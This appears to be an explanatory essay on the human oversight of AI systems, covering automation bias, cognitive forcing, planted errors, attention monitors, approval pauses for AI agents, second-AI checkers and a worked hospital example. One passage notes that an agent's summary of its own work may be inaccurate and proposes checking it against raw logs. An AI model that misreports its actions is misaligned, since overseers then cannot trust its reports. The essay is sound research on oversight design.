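Cognitive forcing means making people think for themselves before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used it before AI, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, depending on their group. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

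| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, the share of the AI's errors that people corrected more than tripled, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, so both *c* and *f* seem to have risen.

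Forcing is also unpopular. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy thinking hard.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of judging first can disappear once people see the machine's answer. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. The people who had judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% of them got this step right, which was not significantly more than the 34% in the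 other group. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first helped.

This resembles Schlicker's experiment, in which doctors gave up correct first answers to match a failing AI. Agudo and colleagues also describe a more favourable test, in which people estimated defendants' risk most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. Making operators answer before they see the AI's output therefore produces an independent answer, but doesn't ensure that they keep it. A deployer can record that answer and use it, as described below.

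### Showing when the machine is unsure

Displaying an AI's confidence in each answer can help operators see which answers to check more closely. The confidence figures have to be accurate, so that about nine in ten answers marked "90% confident" are right. People may still ignore an accurate figure. One of Buçinca's designs showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone.

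Some systems withhold predictions that are likely to be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, who read cases of acute respiratory failure. Withholding unreliable predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant they should make their own assessment.

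A trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a better result. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating given by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the doctors saw both aids together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

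A general warning takes less effort. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. The warning reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. But a general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it could also raise *f*.

### Planted errors and attention monitors

Airport scanners use threat image projection to keep inspectors alert. The software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the inspector whether they spotted it. This makes threats less rare and gives inspectors feedback that real bags seldom provide. In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback made people less likely to miss rare targets afterwards. However, people in such experiments mostly become more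 willing to report a target, so they also raise more false alarms.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. An operator who misses them could take a break, move to other work or retrain. Planted errors also give the deployer a rough estimate of *c*. If an operator catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 68% to 99%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the deployer must be able to remove every one before anyone acts on it.

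Car makers monitor attention more directly. Some cars check for pressure on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to see where the driver is looking. Drivers can learn to pass these checks. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month learned the timing of its reminders and responded before the reminders escalated.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not react. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet when the car failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of them hit it while looking at it. Some had expected the car to avoid the obstacle. An attention monitor can therefore keep drivers from looking away, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do.

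### Practice without the machine

Regular manual work is meant to preserve the skills an operator needs to judge the machine or take over from it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Practice should therefore include both physical handling and the thinking that automation replaces.

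Doctors may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not test whether scheduled practice would have prevented the fall.

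Practising on real cases means giving up the machine's help. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it, so a clinic that set aside 1,000 screenings for unaided practice might miss one or two cancers it would have found with AI. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses avoids this risk and allows immediate feedback, but it takes up working time.

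### What the deployer can see

Some problems are too gradual for any one operator to notice. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right 80% of the time disagreed with a 96% accurate AI in 22.4% of cases. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 80%, they would disagree in 32%. A doctor who sees 25 patients a week would then have about eight disagreements instead of five or six, which could easily be chance. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see about 320 disagreements instead of 224. Chance typically moves that total by only about 13, so the hospital would have clear evidence that something had changed.

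This works only if the hospital records what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. If the hospital records only final decisions, it will miss the AI's failures when doctors defer to the AI.

Disagreements show that something has changed but not who is right, so hospitals can learn more from what happens to patients later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined follow-up scans of patients checked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Where the radiologist had rejected a clot flagged by the AI, the AI and the radiologist both found no clot on 65.4% of the follow-up scans and both found one on 30.8%. Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so this is only indirect evidence about who was right the first time.

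The choice of reference answers can also change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants appeared to over-rely on an AI in 15.6% of cases when the researchers used the original labels for 50 images. The rate fell to 11.4% when they kept only the 27 unambiguous images, and to 7.8%, half the original rate, when they replaced the labels for those 27 with an independent standard.

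Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers also monitor the overseers, for instance by checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Overseers who know that each review is timed can also leave a page open without reading it.

### Pauses, summaries and rotation for AI agents

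An operator cannot check every step an agent takes, so designers have to decide when it should pause for approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval, and explicit checks before consequential actions. An agent might read files freely, for example, but pause before it deletes one or sends a payment. They also suggest presenting related changes together so that the operator can judge them as a unit. With fewer pauses, the operator can give each one more attention, but a designer who misjudges which actions are harmless will let the agent take harmful ones without approval.

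Making people pause does not guarantee that they think carefully. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before the final review, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

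People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than those who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who examined assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than those with no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. These results weakly support adding questions to an agent's plans, and are another reason not to choose a measure because users like it.

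An agent's summary of its work saves reading time but may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing the summary with the raw record of the agent's actions. If an agent reports that it deleted 14 duplicate invoices, the summary could link to the 14 deletions in a log that ordinary software keeps, and to the matching invoices that remain. An accountant could then check a few of the deletions without repeating the whole job.

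Rotation limits fatigue. EU aviation security rules normally allow screeners no more than 20 minutes of continuous image review. People overseeing agents could take shifts or alternate between assisted and unassisted work. But someone who takes over partway through a long task has to learn what the agent has done so far, so handovers work best at the end of a stage.

A more radical approach is to shift the operator's work from approving outputs towards directing the system. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one large autonomous system with many small agents, each with a purpose and procedure that people can follow. In a railway control room, one agent might identify the trains affected by a blocked line, while the controller sets priorities and decides which agents to use. Like the readable models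 described earlier, this reduces the need for explanations. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, and some tasks may not divide into simple enough parts.

### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI can read everything an agent writes without getting tired. If an agent leaves five faults in every 100 programs and a checker catches 80% of them, one fault remains. But if both systems have similar blind spots, the checker will catch fewer of the faults that matter. Dettling and colleagues cite an older proposal to run two independently trained systems and call in a person when they disagree. The traffic light in Qazi's trial used a similar idea, with models from three different families.

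A checker can also trust another machine too much. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) reports on language models that looked for security flaws in code with the help of notes from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

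False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. When a note warned that a check was missing, the models searched the code and found it. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The models tended to accept assurances without looking at the code, and people make a similar error of omission when no alarm sounds.

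Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on the code used to choose it but failed on new code. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step before the audit worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The test covered only individual functions in C and C++, but it gives designers a reason to have a checker examine the evidence before it sees another system's verdict.

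### The case against relying on individual overseers

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such improvements can make most oversight policies effective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

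He also objects that such policies can make matters worse. If a law permits a faulty algorithm as long as a person signs off, the signature makes the algorithm look safe, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when it fails. A pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the risk. Chiodo and colleagues recount that Uber's test car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, and investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

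Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would remain unacceptable even with human oversight. The proposal goes further than the AI Act's duty to design systems that people can oversee.

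The experiments since 2021 support Green's demand for evidence more strongly than his pessimism. Qazi's trial suggests that some measures help, but cognitive forcing has had mixed results, so an agency should test its own arrangement. However, the approval Green proposes takes time, and in the meantime decisions may be left to officials who are slower or less accurate than the algorithm.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that regulators often add a person to an automated system carelessly. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they assume that combining people and machines will give the strengths of both. A combined system also has problems of its own, such as poor handovers.

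They propose stating what the person is for and then regulating person and machine as one system, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, keeping things running in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, and treating the people affected with dignity. A person who listens to a benefits claimant may treat them with dignity without catching any calculation errors, so it would be unfair to judge that person by *c*. It would also be unsafe to rely on them to check the arithmetic.

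This reply explains why poor error correction is not always a reason to remove the person. It does not refute Green, because if the person's stated role is to correct errors, somebody still has to show that they can do it.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* for an even broader view of the system, because professionals develop the judgement that oversight requires by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. If staff consult an AI instead of each other, they may lose some of that judgement.

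### How the role limits what a person can correct

The formal account by Chiodo and colleagues, introduced at the start, helps test whether a role is realistic. The Uber driver's role was trivial monitoring, which meant the driver could brake but could not tell the software that the object ahead was a pedestrian. Trivial monitoring makes sense only if stopping is safe and the warning comes early enough.

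Endpoint action limits a person to what the machine presents. Guards who search only the visitors a scanner has flagged can clear false alarms, but they won't find a weapon the scanner missed. The machine may also provide too little information. When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in 2019, the alarm system alerted the employee on duty but did not give the fire's exact location. The employee, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

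Extensive interaction with an automated system lets people correct the work along the way, but it can exhaust them, and many small exchanges may barely change the result. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the outcome depends on many contributions from both the person and the system. Replacing the interaction with a single choice at the end is seldom practical, because 20 yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a menu of just over a million options, too many for anyone to read.

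### A worked example: checking scans for blood clots

Suppose a hospital buys an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism on CT scans. The hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have a clot. The AI and the radiologists each find 90% of the clots. The AI raises a false alarm for 5% of patients without a clot, and the radiologists for 3%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that the AI's and radiologists' mistakes are independent.

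The hospital first has to choose the radiologists' role.

| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists per year | Clots missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists work without AI | 10,000 | 100 |
| Radiologists read only the scans the AI flags | 1,350 | 190 |
| Radiologists and AI both read every scan, and another radiologist settles disagreements | 10,873 | 10 at best |

Reading only flagged scans saves the most work, but radiologists never see the 100 clots the AI misses, and they miss another 90 among those it flags. The hospital wants to find more clots, so it chooses the last arrangement. A radiologist records an answer before seeing the AI's and cannot change it afterwards. This prevents the radiologist from giving up a correct answer to match the AI's. If the two answers differ, a colleague decides between them without knowing which came from the AI. The figure of ten missed clots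 assumes that this colleague is always right.

Next, the radiologists learn which scans the AI is meant for, how well it performs on each of the hospital's scanners, and what kinds of clot it tends to miss. The screen distinguishes "no clot found" from "scan not analysed", so that nobody mistakes a missing result for an all-clear. When the colleague settles a disagreement, the screen marks the suspected clot, whether the AI or the radiologist reported it, because checking one blood vessel is quicker than searching the whole scan.

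For the first few months, the hospital runs the AI without showing anyone its answers, and uses the results to replace the assumed figures with its own. It also tests whether radiologists working with the AI find more clots than radiologists alone, as Green would require. Later, it occasionally inserts old scans with known clots among the new ones, and removes them before they reach a patient's record. Radiologists need no separate practice sessions, because they read every scan unaided first.

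Clots that both the radiologist and the AI miss are the hardest errors to find. If a hospital reread ten scans a week in which both had found nothing, it would find, on average, fewer than one such clot a year. It would do better to check whether patients with a clear scan return with a clot.

Finally, the hospital sets a stopping rule before it starts using the AI. It counts the clots that the AI missed but a radiologist found and a colleague confirmed. At the assumed rates, there should be about 90 a year, or 7.5 a month. If the count reaches 15 in any month, a named doctor must switch the AI off until the hospital knows why. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one month in 100. If the AI began to miss twice as many clots, the count would have a roughly even chance of reaching 15 in any one month and a 90% chance of doing so within three months. The radiologists could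 work without the AI, since they already read every scan.

This arrangement adds 873 readings a year and removes none. A hospital that bought the AI to reduce its radiologists' workload would need a different arrangement, and would have to show that it missed no more clots than the radiologists did on their own.
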